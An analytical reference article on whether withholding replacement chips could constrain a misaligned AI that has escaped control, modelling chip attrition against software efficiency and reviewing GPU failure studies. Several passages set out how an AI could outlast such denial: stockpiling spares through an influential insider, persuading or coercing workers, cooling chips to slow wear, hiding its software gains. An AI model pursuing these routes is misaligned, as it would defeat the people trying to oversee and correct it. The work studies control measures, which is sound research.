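# Chip Wear Against Software Efficiency: Could Control of Replacement Chips Constrain a Misaligned AI?

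## What denying chips to a misaligned AI means

Chip denial means withholding new chips, spare parts and servicing from an AI system or whoever runs it. Writers on AI risk discuss it as a possible way to constrain an AI that has escaped human control. Computer hardware wears out and people run the factories that replace it, so an AI at odds with people would have to run on a shrinking stock of machines. But AI software also becomes more efficient over time. If the same work takes fewer chips each year, the shrinking stock might last the AI a long time, perhaps as long as it needs.

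The chips are accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which do the arithmetic of AI models far faster than ordinary processors can. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. A model is a file containing a very long list of numbers. Its developer sets those numbers by training, which means running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the numbers until its output improves. Using the trained model is called inference. Training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, while inference for a single copy takes only a small number. The file is easy to copy, but a copy can't do anything without accelerators to run on, so chips are a natural place to look for a limit on what an AI can do.

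Few firms can make these chips. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes C. C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, telling investors in 2026 that cloud companies had named his firm's silicon, rather than electric power, as their bottleneck. But those companies were trying to expand, and an AI that only had to keep running on the chips it already held would be much less affected by the shortage.

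A misaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with those of the people who made it or use it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, describes systems "pursuing goals at odds with humanity's goals" in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. People disagree about how likely such an AI is and how far it would get. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict human extinction in a book, but Lawfare's review lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions they leave unsettled.

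This scenario assumes that an AI is already acting against human wishes and can use existing accelerators. It may have broken into data centers, or a company or government may be running it after being deceived or threatened. People have failed to switch off the accelerators (if they could, they would not need to withhold parts), but they still control the chip factories, the spare parts and the technicians who can service the equipment.

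The idea of using chip factories to control computing predates the present kind of AI. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay about delaying the emulation of human brains on computers, pointed out that fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, in plants so expensive that production couldn't be cheaply spread among smaller ones. It argued that governments acting together could therefore slow computing by regulating those plants. But it also noted that brain emulation would need enormous computing power in any case, while AI written from scratch might need far less if programmers found efficient algorithms, so restricting hardware would delay emulation more reliably than AI.

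### The case for lasting leverage

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. In a reply for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger argues that people can lose such a conflict without the AI winning it. He writes that "murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI).

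He argues that AI systems depend on people for both electricity and chips. The systems draw power from a grid, where people run the power plants and other people replace the countless parts that break. He puts the life of a GPU at about five to seven years. Replacing GPUs requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key firms at each step, spread across the world. Much of the knowledge is held by engineers who learned it through apprenticeship, and other organizations have had trouble copying it.

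Heninger considers four objections. The first is that the AI might work out how to do all this itself. He grants that it might, but until it tried, it would be staking its future on untested skills, and even robots as dexterous as people would still have to learn the particular jobs. The second is that the AI could practice first, but people would notice it making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The third is that it might enslave or persuade the people who have the skills. Heninger thinks this would be harder than winning over a small, selected group, because so many people in so many countries are involved. The fourth is that the AI might not care whether it survives. That would also weaken the usual argument for expecting it to seize power, which is that power serves almost any long-term goal, though Heninger allows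 that murder-suicide happens among humans and remains a worry.

The answer about persuasion seems the least secure of these. An AI would need only enough of the staff at enough sites, not everyone with a relevant skill, and many of them could do their ordinary jobs without knowing whom they were serving. That is still a very large number of people for a whole semiconductor supply chain, but not for one data center and the power station next to it.

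Heninger also argues that an AI that plans ahead would see that it needs people and would hold back. Chip denial has a second effect that doesn't depend on the AI's foresight. Accelerators fail, so without replacements even an AI that was reckless about its own survival would lose computing power year by year, though it might do its damage long before that mattered.

*The Silicon Leash*, an essay on relations between people and a future superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), estimates that the dependence would last at least 10 to 20 years. The estimate rests largely on the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. These machines print circuits with light that has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. A laser produces the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each of them twice. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines.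 Developing them took 17 years and more than €6 billion, and ASML relies on over 5,000 suppliers. A factory that uses them costs $20 to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build.

Owning the equipment is not enough either. TSMC and Samsung both buy from ASML, yet at the 3-nanometer generation the essay puts TSMC's yield (the share of chips that work) at over 90% and Samsung's at about 50%. These are outside estimates, but such a large gap between two rich, experienced firms suggests that yield depends on more than machinery and manuals. TSMC sent American engineers for its Arizona factory to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of hands-on training, and everyone involved in that transfer was cooperating. On this account, an AI that took the factories by force would not get the know-how.

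*The Silicon Leash* gives a good argument that an AI could not soon make advanced chips without people, but a weaker one that it would soon need any. Its chain of dependence starts from next-generation chips, which an AI would want in order to grow. An AI that could manage with the accelerators already in the world's data centers would be much less constrained, and 10 to 20 years without a chip factory would hurt it only if its stock of working chips ran short within that time.

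### Workarounds

A reader replying to Heninger's essay at AI Impacts accepts that a power-seeking AI would need people for "more than zero days" and says the interesting question is how many more. The commenter argues that Heninger never tries to see the problem from the AI's side and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". The commenter suggests starting from a person with the kind of influence people might soon give an AI, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to make it easier for an AI to run without humans.

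The reply does not list the measures, but some are easy to think of. Such an officer could approve a warehouse of spare accelerators, or a solar plant with batteries on the data center's own land, and neither would look strange in a company's accounts. These preparations would let the AI last longer without a chip factory, and they are much less conspicuous than the semiconductor manufacturing that Heninger expects people to notice.

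Other readers responded to the copy of Heninger's essay on the forum LessWrong, titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. One objected that an AI able to kill everybody at once would presumably have secured its independence first, since such a competent planner would be unlikely to overlook its own power supply. Another suggested several possibilities, including a much simpler way of making chips and enough automated industry to give the AI years to learn repairs. Even so, this commenter expected that the quickest route to self-sufficiency, and the one requiring the fewest resources, would involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. Those humans would not necessarily be in a position to refuse to help.

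### Self-sufficient AI, and software gains that run out

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026) describes the condition under which denying chips to an AI would no longer matter. It proposes replacing the vague term "artificial general intelligence" with a milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. Such a population includes the AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. If every human suddenly died, the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. An AI that could in principle build and repair power plants is not yet self-sufficient if people still do that work. Cotra thinks the milestone will more likely than not be reached within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

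Cotra writes that the AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their physical infrastructure just to keep running. To multiply, they might at first work only on their own software. They could train smaller models to imitate the larger ones, or find other ways to fit more copies onto the same hardware. But "they'd eventually mine out pure software improvements", and further growth would then require quartz mines, silicon wafers, lithography machines and new power stations.

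Cotra makes this remark in passing and about growth, but the dispute over chip denial is about the same point. A software gain that lets an AI run twice as many copies on its present chips would also let it run its current number of copies on half the chips. An AI cut off from new hardware could use the gain to make up for the chips it loses.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has 1,000 accelerators and needs all of them for a task. Over a year, 100 fail beyond repair, while better software cuts the number the task requires to 500. The AI then has 900 working accelerators, 400 more than it needs. The attrition rate, the share of working chips permanently lost in a year net of repairs, is 10%. The efficiency factor, how many times as much of a fixed task one chip can do after a year of software improvement, is 2. If the software then stops improving, the task still needs 500 accelerators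 but chips keep failing, so the stock eventually falls below 500.

How much later depends on how far software could reduce the need for chips before the gains stopped. The efficiency ceiling is the total factor still available, and Cotra's "eventually" gives no estimate of it. Heninger's essay accounts for how long GPUs last but not for the falling need for them. Anyone who expects software to rescue the AI must explain why the gains would continue for long enough. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* offers a reason to think they would not. Programmers fully exploited the old Atari game consoles long ago, and no engineer is likely to get a modern game engine running on one. The comparison is fair evidence that fixed hardware has a ceiling, but it doesn't show how far present AI software is below its own.

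### What the AI needs the chips for

How soon a shortage would constrain the AI also depends on what the AI is trying to do. A convenient measure is slack, the number of working chips the AI has divided by the number it needs for a given purpose. At a slack of 1, the AI has no chips to spare.

An AI that aims only to keep running needs the fewest chips. It needs enough accelerators for one copy of itself, or for several copies in different places as insurance, along with power and cooling. Software gains directly reduce the number of chips it needs, because its task stays the same from year to year. Denying it chips would therefore probably take a very long time to shut it down. It would also be less dangerous in the meantime than an AI with larger aims, unless it was waiting for something.

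The number of chips an AI needs to hold its position against people depends on how many they have. If people control the factories, they can keep adding accelerators. If they also find or copy the AI's software improvements, those improvements no longer offset its hardware losses. The AI's slack could then fall even in a year when none of its chips failed. However, Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. An AI in that position could order replacement chips like any other customer, and people would have lost their leverage before the hardware wore out.

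Building its own chip supply would very likely take the AI the most computing, because it would have to direct many machines while working out industrial processes it had never run. The total depends heavily on how much computing each machine needs. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* acknowledges that if operating every robot took a data center of 10,000 high-end GPUs, the story of an AI rebuilding industry without people "basically falls apart". At that rate, only a thousand robots would occupy ten million GPUs, compared with a thousand GPUs at one per robot.

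This purpose differs from the others in that the AI can end its dependence on chips made by people. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce anything in a sector without people, however slowly or badly. An AI that reached adequacy in chipmaking and everything chipmaking depends on would not yet match the human industry, but it would only need to make replacements faster than its old accelerators failed. From then on, people could no longer deny it chips by cutting off supply from their own factories.

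The same stock of chips can therefore be more than enough for one goal and too small for another. Imagine an AI with 100,000 accelerators that needs 100 to keep running, 50,000 to hold its position and 200,000 to build a chip industry. Its slack is 1,000 for running, 2 for holding its position and 0.5 for building the industry. Denying it new chips could keep it from ever starting on a factory and weaken its position within some years, but still leave it running for decades.

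## How chip losses and efficiency gains combine

A short formula describes the combined effect of chip failures and software improvements. It is original to this reference, not taken from a published model, and the inputs below are only illustrative.

After t years at an annual attrition rate of a, an AI has a fraction (1 − a)^t of its original accelerators still working. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the American standards agency NIST, calls such a stock a non-repairable population, meaning that failed items leave it permanently and the original members decline in number until none are left. A technician may still repair a failed server with accelerators from another one, but under chip denial those come from the same stock.

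Meanwhile the task needs fewer chips. With an efficiency factor of G, a task that takes 1,000 chips today takes 1,000/G^t after t years. Dividing the chips held by the chips needed gives the slack of an AI that started with slack S:

slack after t years = S × [(1 − a) × G]^t

Denial binds when this falls below 1, because the AI then has too few chips for its purpose.

Whether that ever happens depends on (1 − a) × G. If the product is above 1, slack grows every year, and an AI that starts with enough chips never runs short. If it is below 1, slack shrinks and the AI eventually runs short, however many chips it started with. A larger starting stock delays the shortage, but the delay grows much more slowly than the stock. With an attrition rate of 80% and an efficiency factor of 3, slack shrinks to 0.6 of its value each year, so a starting slack of 10 lasts 4.5 years and a starting slack of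 100 lasts 9 years.

### Break-even attrition

Slack stays level when (1 − a) × G equals 1. Solving for a gives the break-even attrition, the yearly loss that exactly cancels the software gains:

break-even attrition = 1 − 1/G

| Efficiency factor G | Time for the need to halve | Break-even attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3 years | 9% |
| 1.5 | 1.7 years | 33% |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 67% |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 83% |
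| 16 | 3 months | 94% |

Even slow software progress offsets a lot of chip wear. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* attributes a widely repeated failure rate for accelerators, 9% a year, to a Meta study of its Llama model. Software that got only 10% more out of each chip every year would cancel that loss. If efficiency tripled every year, the AI would have to lose more than two thirds of its chips annually before its slack began to shrink.

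In terms of half-lives, denying replacement chips constrains the AI only if its stock of chips halves faster than its need for them. At a loss of 9% a year, the stock takes about 7.3 years to halve. For the need, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing required to train a language model to a set performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, which is an efficiency factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, which puts break-even attrition between 81% and 45% a year. Even 45% is far above 9%, but the estimate is for training, and the figure for running a finished model could be different.

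### An example

Consider an AI that holds 100,000 accelerators and needs 10,000 of them. It loses 9% of its stock each year, and its efficiency factor is 3.

| Year | Working chips | Chips needed | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 91,000 | 3,333 | 27 |
| 2 | 82,800 | 1,111 | 75 |
| 3 | 75,400 | 370 | 203 |

After three years, the AI has lost a quarter of its chips, but its slack is twenty times its starting value. Wear has made little difference. If no chips had failed, slack would have reached 270.

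The formula stops making sense by the ninth year of the example, when it implies that the AI needs less than one chip for work that once took 10,000. Software might conceivably achieve that for some narrow task, but that isn't a safe assumption for a capable AI, so the efficiency factor can't simply stay at 3.

Efficiency growth may also be uneven while it lasts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains in training language models, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computing, to a single change: the move from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, on which today's language models are built. This suggests that long periods of small refinements separate rare large jumps, so an AI with little slack could run short while it waited for the next jump. If its software stood still for six years while it lost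 9% of its chips annually, it would have 57% of its stock left and would need a starting slack of about 1.8 to get through. At the same rate of loss, an AI with a slack of 10 could wait 24 years.

The formula also assumes that software improves at the same rate however few chips the AI has left. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives this some support. It counted how many past innovations people could have developed under various limits on computing, and concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how much algorithmic progress depends on computing for experiments. If it depends heavily, each lost chip both reduces the AI's computing power and slows the software gains that were making up for the loss.

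### A limit on software gains

If the efficiency ceiling is F, the AI's need for chips stops falling once software has cut it by that factor. After that, denying replacement chips constrains the AI once the surviving share of its original chips falls below 1/(S × F).

If software gains are limited to a factor of 10, the AI in the example could cut its need from 10,000 chips to 1,000, which is 1% of its original stock. If it lost 9% of its remaining chips each year, its stock would fall below 1,000 after 49 years. It would run short after 24 years with no software gains, and after 73 years if the limit were a factor of 100.

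The condition no longer depends on the efficiency factor. An AI whose software improves threefold each year reaches a ceiling of 10 in about two years, and one with a factor of 1.5 takes nearly six, but both run short in the same year. This holds as long as attrition stays below break-even while the gains last. Otherwise the AI may run short before it reaches the ceiling. The speed of software progress therefore matters less here than how much progress is left. Doubling either the ceiling or the starting slack delays the shortage by one half-life of the chips, or 7.3 years at 9% attrition.

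If software efficiency could improve at most tenfold, denying the AI replacement chips would eventually constrain it, but only after half a century. That is too long to be of much use to people in a conflict with it. The wait would be much shorter only if the chips failed faster.

### Chips that fail faster with age

Chips might fail at a higher rate as they get older. Engineers call the usual pattern a bathtub curve. According to NIST, the failure rate of most products starts high, drops within weeks or a few months as the defective units fail, and then stays roughly level for most of their useful life. It climbs again when materials wear out. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* describes the same phases for semiconductors and says the failure rate rises exponentially in the last one.

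A constant attrition rate fits the flat part of the curve. NIST recommends it when neither early failures nor wear-out is a concern, but wear-out clearly matters over several decades. The usual replacement is the Weibull model, in which the share of units surviving after t years is exp[−(t/L)^k]. L sets the time scale, and the shape k determines how the failure rate changes with age. The rate is constant when k is 1 and rises with age when k is greater than 1. The NIST handbook's example is a fuel pump with a shape of 1.5, a time scale of 8,000 hours and 800 hours of use a year. About 30% of the pumps fail in the first five years. By the same formula, nearly half of those still working fail in the next five.

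The table compares two stocks of 100,000 new chips that both halve in 7.3 years. One loses 9% of its remaining chips each year. The other follows a Weibull model with an invented shape parameter of 3 and a scale parameter of 8.3 years.

| Year | Chips left, constant 9% loss | Chips left, loss rising with age |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62,400 | 80,400 |
| 10 | 38,900 | 17,400 |
| 15 | 24,300 | about 280 |
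| 20 | 15,200 | 0 |

Aging helps the AI at first because fewer chips fail in the early years, but most of them then fail within a few years of each other. The AI in the example, with a slack of 10 and a ceiling of 10, runs short after 14 years, compared with 49 under constant attrition. Raising the ceiling to 100 delays the shortage only to year 16, a gain of 2 years compared with 24 under constant attrition. The gain is small because the stock shrinks so quickly by then that needing a tenth as many chips makes little difference.

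So it matters a lot what people mean by the life of a chip. If the five to seven years that AI Impacts gives for a GPU are the average time to failure under a constant failure rate, 13% to 18% of the remaining chips fail each year, and some would still work decades later. If nearly all GPUs instead wear out when they are five to seven years old, an AI that can't replace them has almost no working GPUs left by year eight, however efficient its software becomes. Long-term data that could settle this are scarce even for ordinary chips. Texas Instruments notes that manufacturers rarely have enough to calibrate a bathtub curve for a particular product.

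A real stock would decline less abruptly than the one in the table, because its owners would have bought the chips over several years. The AI could also slow the aging. Many electronic failures come from chemical reactions or from atoms drifting through the material, and NIST gives an equation for how heat speeds these up. The effect depends on the activation energy of the process, a measure of how strongly it responds to temperature. For a process at 0.5 electronvolts, going from 25°C to 125°C makes failure come 133 times sooner. By the same equation, a chip cooled from 80°C to 60°C would take about 2.7 times as long to fail from that process. An AI with ten times the chips it needs could run them slowly and cool, or leave some switched off as spares. But it would have to avoid switching them on and off too often, since repeated heating and cooling cracks the solder.

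### Leakage

Chip denial may also be incomplete. Suppose r replacement chips reach the AI each year. While its stock is large, the AI loses more chips than it gains, so the stock shrinks. As it shrinks, fewer chips fail each year, until losses equal arrivals. At a constant attrition rate a, this happens when a × stock = r, so the stock settles at r/a instead of falling to zero.

At 9% attrition, 900 replacement chips a year maintain a stock of 10,000 indefinitely, so the AI in the example would never run short, even with no software gains. If software could cut its need to 1,000 chips, 90 a year would be enough. With leakage, denial therefore constrains the AI only if the stock that leaked chips can sustain, r/a, is smaller than the minimum number of chips the task would need after all possible software gains.

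Enforcement therefore has to get stricter as software improves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly argues that, under an agreed halt to AI development, governments may have to monitor more computing as dangerous activities come to need less of it. A leak of 90 chips a year is probably much harder to stop than one of 900, and inspectors who let 90 through might reasonably think they were doing well.

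A single delivery of chips has a different effect from a continuing supply, because the delivered chips eventually fail too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on this difference. It presumes approval for sales of AI chips between member states, because chips typically have a lifecycle of only a few years, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, which could produce chips for many years. The reasoning about equipment also applies to a misaligned AI, but the reasoning about chips applies less well, because companies often retire working hardware when newer machines are cheaper to run, while an AI that can't buy newer machines would keep the old ones until they broke. At 9% annual attrition, about half of a smuggled batch would still be working after seven years.

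The same formula applies to chips the AI makes in its own factory. A factory producing 900 usable accelerators a year would not be commercially viable, but it would be enough for the AI in the example.

### A need that grows with human strength

So far, we have assumed that the task stays the same from year to year. But if an AI has to hold its position against people, the task grows as those people add chips.

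Assume that the AI must keep some fixed fraction of the computing power that people have, counting both the number of chips and how much the software gets out of each. If both sides use the same software, every gain helps them equally and G cancels. What remains is the growth of human-held chips. If their number rises by a share h each year, then:

slack after t years = S × [(1 − a)/(1 + h)]^t

This shrinks even when software progress is very fast. An AI that has 100,000 accelerators and initially needs 50,000 to hold its position has a slack of 2. With 9% attrition and human-held chips growing by 30% a year, it runs short in just under two years. If its chips never failed, it would last about 2.6 years. Most of the pressure comes from people adding chips while the AI cannot, so in this case denying it new chips works fairly quickly even if its hardware hardly wears.

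In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) reach a similar result for competing developers. Better efficiency lets a small developer train a model that only large ones could afford before (the access effect), and lets every developer get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). If all developers have equal access to the improvements, those who spend the most on computing stay ahead. They add that when models compete directly and one side's gain is the other's loss, even a small lead may bring outsized benefits. The paper is about companies training models, but a conflict between people and an AI would have the same structure.

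Efficiency gains cancel if the two sides share their software. If the AI keeps its improvements secret, its slack is multiplied each year by (1 − a)/(1 + h) times the ratio of its own efficiency factor to the human one. With a = 9% and h = 30%, its slack doesn't shrink if its factor is at least 1.43 times the human one, for example 3 against 2.1. An AI that does research better than people could plausibly keep up that lead for a while. People would then have a strong reason to steal or copy its software, and the gains would cancel again if they did.

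More chips may also eventually stop helping people. Pilz and colleagues note that many applications have a performance ceiling, and that smaller developers catch up as the leaders approach it. They also warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favor the attacker so heavily that even superior models can't provide a defense. For such an attack, the number of chips the AI needs doesn't depend on how many chips people have, and its own software gains again count in full toward reducing that number.

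## How often AI chips fail and how long they last

The widely quoted estimate that 9% of chips are lost each year is based on one training run at Meta. A journalist extrapolated it from interruptions to the run, but a chip can still work after an interruption.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected stops during 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta attributed 148 of the stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, a Tom's Hardware article, Shilov extrapolated these GPU and memory faults to an annual rate of about 9%.

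The annual rate is the number of interruptions divided by the number of GPUs, multiplied by 365/54. The result depends on which interruptions are counted.

| Interruptions counted | Number | Per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| "Faulty GPU" only | 148 | 6.1 |
| Those plus high-bandwidth memory | 220 | 9.1 |
| All GPU faults | 268 | 11.1 |
| All unexpected interruptions | 419 | 17.3 |

Shilov also gives 27% as the loss over three years, which is three times 9%. If 9% of the remaining GPUs fail each year, the three-year total is 25%. He thought GPUs were likely to fail more often after a year in service, which would make both figures too low.

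Meta's paper lists the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the 419 unexpected interruptions, and Shilov repeats this figure, but 148 is 35% of 419. The paper's counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably wrong. GPU faults of all kinds would then account for 64% of the interruptions, not the 58.7% in the paper's text.

### Interruptions and dead chips

All the GPUs in the Llama 3 run trained one model in sync, so a fault in a single GPU could force the whole job to restart. Software handled nearly all of these cases, and people had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days. Some GPUs may still have been broken, since the software could have moved the job to healthy servers and left the faulty one for a technician. Meta's list of causes doesn't distinguish GPUs that needed only a restart from those that never worked again.

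One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) traced 37 interruptions in a later Meta training job to seven servers. Counting each interruption as a dead machine would overstate the number of dead machines at least fivefold.

That later job ran on about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, as in Meta's older clusters, this comes to about 10 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year, compared with 17 in the Llama 3 run. Faulty processors and high-bandwidth memory caused 205 of the 678 interruptions, or about 3 per 100 GPUs per year, a third of the Llama 3 run's rate of 9 for the same causes.

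Some of the improvement may be only apparent, because Salpekar and colleagues credit it partly to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". An operator who removes suspect GPUs early will have fewer interruptions but lose at least as many chips. Another 122 interruptions came from devices on PCIe, the connection that joins GPUs and storage drives to the rest of a server. Some of those devices were GPUs, and if all of them were, the rate would be about 5 per 100 GPUs per year.

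Interruption rates can also be far above 9%. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) studied two Meta clusters built from the A100, the generation before the H100. The data cover 11 months, 4 million jobs and over 150 million GPU-hours. The larger cluster, with about 16,000 GPUs, had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, and the smaller one, with about 8,000, had 2.34. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 30 and 11 failures per 100 GPUs per year.

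Most of these failures can't have been dead chips, since the count includes faults in network links and file systems. The rate on the larger cluster also varied too much for wear to explain, from about 2.5 failures per 1,000 server-days in some periods to as high as 17.5 in others. In late 2023 the main cause was a driver bug, which Meta's engineers fixed. In the spring of 2024 it was a file system problem, which became visible when they added an automatic check. That summer, network links on a handful of servers caused another spike.

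Kokolis and colleagues distinguish transient hardware errors from permanent ones, which require the vendor to repair or replace the hardware. They also report that technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster as on the smaller. This ratio doesn't give an annual loss, but the comparison is useful because the two clusters followed the same design. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that the larger cluster's workloads may have put more strain on its GPUs. If so, an AI with chips to spare could lose fewer of them by using them more gently.

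A much smaller training run had one of the highest reported failure rates for GPUs alone. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites one to two GPU failures a week on a cluster of 384 GPUs that trained the language model BLOOM. That would be 14% to 27% of the GPUs a year if none returned to service, but the survey doesn't specify whether any did. It suggests that recent GPUs might be error-prone because of rapid development, rushed delivery and higher power consumption.

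### Counting replacements

A count of replaced GPUs gives a much better estimate of the attrition rate than a count of interruptions, but replacement counts are rare. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) includes one for Delta, a system at the University of Illinois. It covers 895 days for its 448 A100s and 146 days for its 608 H100s. The table shows the main errors and the replacements, with the last row calculated from the paper's numbers.

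| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-management errors | 8,863 | 1,737 |
| Errors in the GPU's control processor | 3,857 | 3 |
| Errors in links between GPUs | 1,922 | 0 |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per 100 GPUs per year | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The A100s had 14,821 critical errors in all, about 13 per GPU per year. Delta's operators had to replace only four of the GPUs, which would no longer start up. Memory-management errors can come from a driver bug or an invalid request by a program, and restarting the GPU clears most of the other errors.

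These counts are too small to give a precise annual rate. If replacements happen at random, four replacements are compatible with a true rate of 0.1% to 0.9% a year, and two H100 replacements in 146 days are compatible with 0.1% to 3%. Even 3% is only a third of the 9% from the Llama 3 run.

Both of the replaced H100s had memory faults, and memory seems to be the weak part of the newer chip. An H100 on Delta averaged 88,768 hours (about 10 years) between uncorrectable memory errors, compared with 283,271 hours (about 32 years) for an A100. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the H100's larger memory, 96 gigabytes compared with the A100's 40. They also suspect its lower signaling voltage and the difficulty of cooling its taller memory stacks.

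When a row of memory cells fails, a GPU can permanently replace it with one of up to 512 spare rows the next time it restarts. The H100 has no more spare rows than the A100, despite its larger memory. Replacement failed eight times on Delta's H100s, which Cui and colleagues attribute to a lack of spare rows, and never on its A100s. In most of these cases, the GPU could still isolate the damaged area and keep running. An AI could keep using chips in this condition, but it could not restore their spare rows.

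Delta may put less strain on its GPUs than a large AI company would. Liquid cooling keeps its A100s at an average of 40°C and its H100s at 37°C, and they are busy only 51% and 41% of the time, respectively. Each H100 also shares a module with a CPU, which may make it more reliable than H100s sold separately.

The count of replacements also leaves out the period before Delta opened to users, when its operators tested the system hard and replaced defective hardware. During that period, errors occurred across the A100 system every 0.15 hours on average, compared with every 1.4 hours afterward. That fits the high early failure rate in the bathtub curve, which an AI that took over chips already in service would mostly avoid. Over the two and a half years after Delta opened, the error rate rose and fell with no clear trend.

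Owners lose computing time while faulty GPUs wait for a restart or a technician. A GPU server on Delta was available about 99.3% to 99.4% of the time. From this, Cui and colleagues project that a large job would need 5% more servers than it uses at any moment to stay available 99.9% of the time. An AI that needed 10,000 working chips for such a job would have to hold 10,500. Holding the extra 500 reduces its spare capacity once, while permanent chip failures reduce it every year.

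Larger studies of these GPUs don't establish how many fail permanently. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) covers 67.77 million GPU-hours of error logs from 10,693 A100s on three supercomputers, including Delta. The logs average only about nine months per GPU. They record memory errors, and a GPU can keep working after most of these.

### Chips that go wrong silently

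Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong numbers, a problem called silent data corruption. Meta blamed it for six of the interruptions in the Llama 3 run. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults in GPUs, cites a Google estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini training. The paper also warns that heavy training loads can bring out latent defects in chips that passed the manufacturer's tests.

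A chip that sometimes gives wrong results is less useful to an AI short of hardware, and finding it takes effort. Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 interruptions to numerical faults of this kind in seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values, and the engineers used the position of those parameters to find the server that held them. They then wrote a tool that runs the same training steps on different servers and compares the results. An AI could use the same method without any new parts. Seven servers out of roughly 4,000 is also a small loss, though some corruption may have gone unnoticed.

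### Survival over several years

Studies of A100s and H100s cover at most a few years, so evidence about longer lifespans has to come from older machines. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran from 2012 to 2019, and researchers later used its records to work out what share of its GPUs survived to each age. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, a 2026 blog post by Goedecke, reproduces and discusses the researchers' survival curves.

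Each of Titan's cabinets held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered at the bottom. GPUs in the bottom cage lasted longer than those in the top cage, where the air was already warm when it arrived. Over 95% of the GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the lowest positions and above 60% in the highest.

If 90% of GPUs survive six years, the loss is 1.7% a year, and if 60% survive, it is 8.2%. These loss rates are upper limits, because the true survival rates were somewhat higher. Still, GPUs of the same model in the same cage seem to have survived at very different rates depending on their position.

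The worst-placed GPUs in that cage also seem to have failed faster as they aged. If 95% of them survived the first three years and 60% survived six, annual losses rose from 1.7% in the first three years to 14% in the next three. A Weibull curve through those two points has a shape parameter of 3.3, which means the failure rate rises steeply with age. That curve leaves 6% of the GPUs working at year ten, while a constant loss of 8.2% a year, which gives the same six-year survival, would leave 43%. For the GPUs in the lowest positions, the same calculation gives a shape parameter of about 1, so they show no sign of aging within six years.

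This is a rough calculation. The 95% is for the whole bottom cage, so the highest positions may already have been doing worse at three years. A weakness in one component could also have caused the late losses without general wear. Titan's operators also replaced some GPUs before they failed. The original study tried to allow for this, but Goedecke says he didn't check how.

Goedecke uses the bottom cage to separate the life of a GPU from the effects of poor cooling. That is reasonable for his question, but it leaves out the GPUs that did worst. An AI would have to run chips wherever they were, and people trying to constrain it might be able to interfere with the cooling.

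### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

A much shorter estimate also circulates widely. Shilov reported that data center GPUs last one to two years, or three at most, at the 60% to 70% utilization typical of cloud companies. He took this from a post on X by Tech Fund, an anonymous technology investor, who was quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet. Shilov could not verify the architect's name, so he did not fully trust the claim, but he found it plausible because these GPUs use 700 watts or more.

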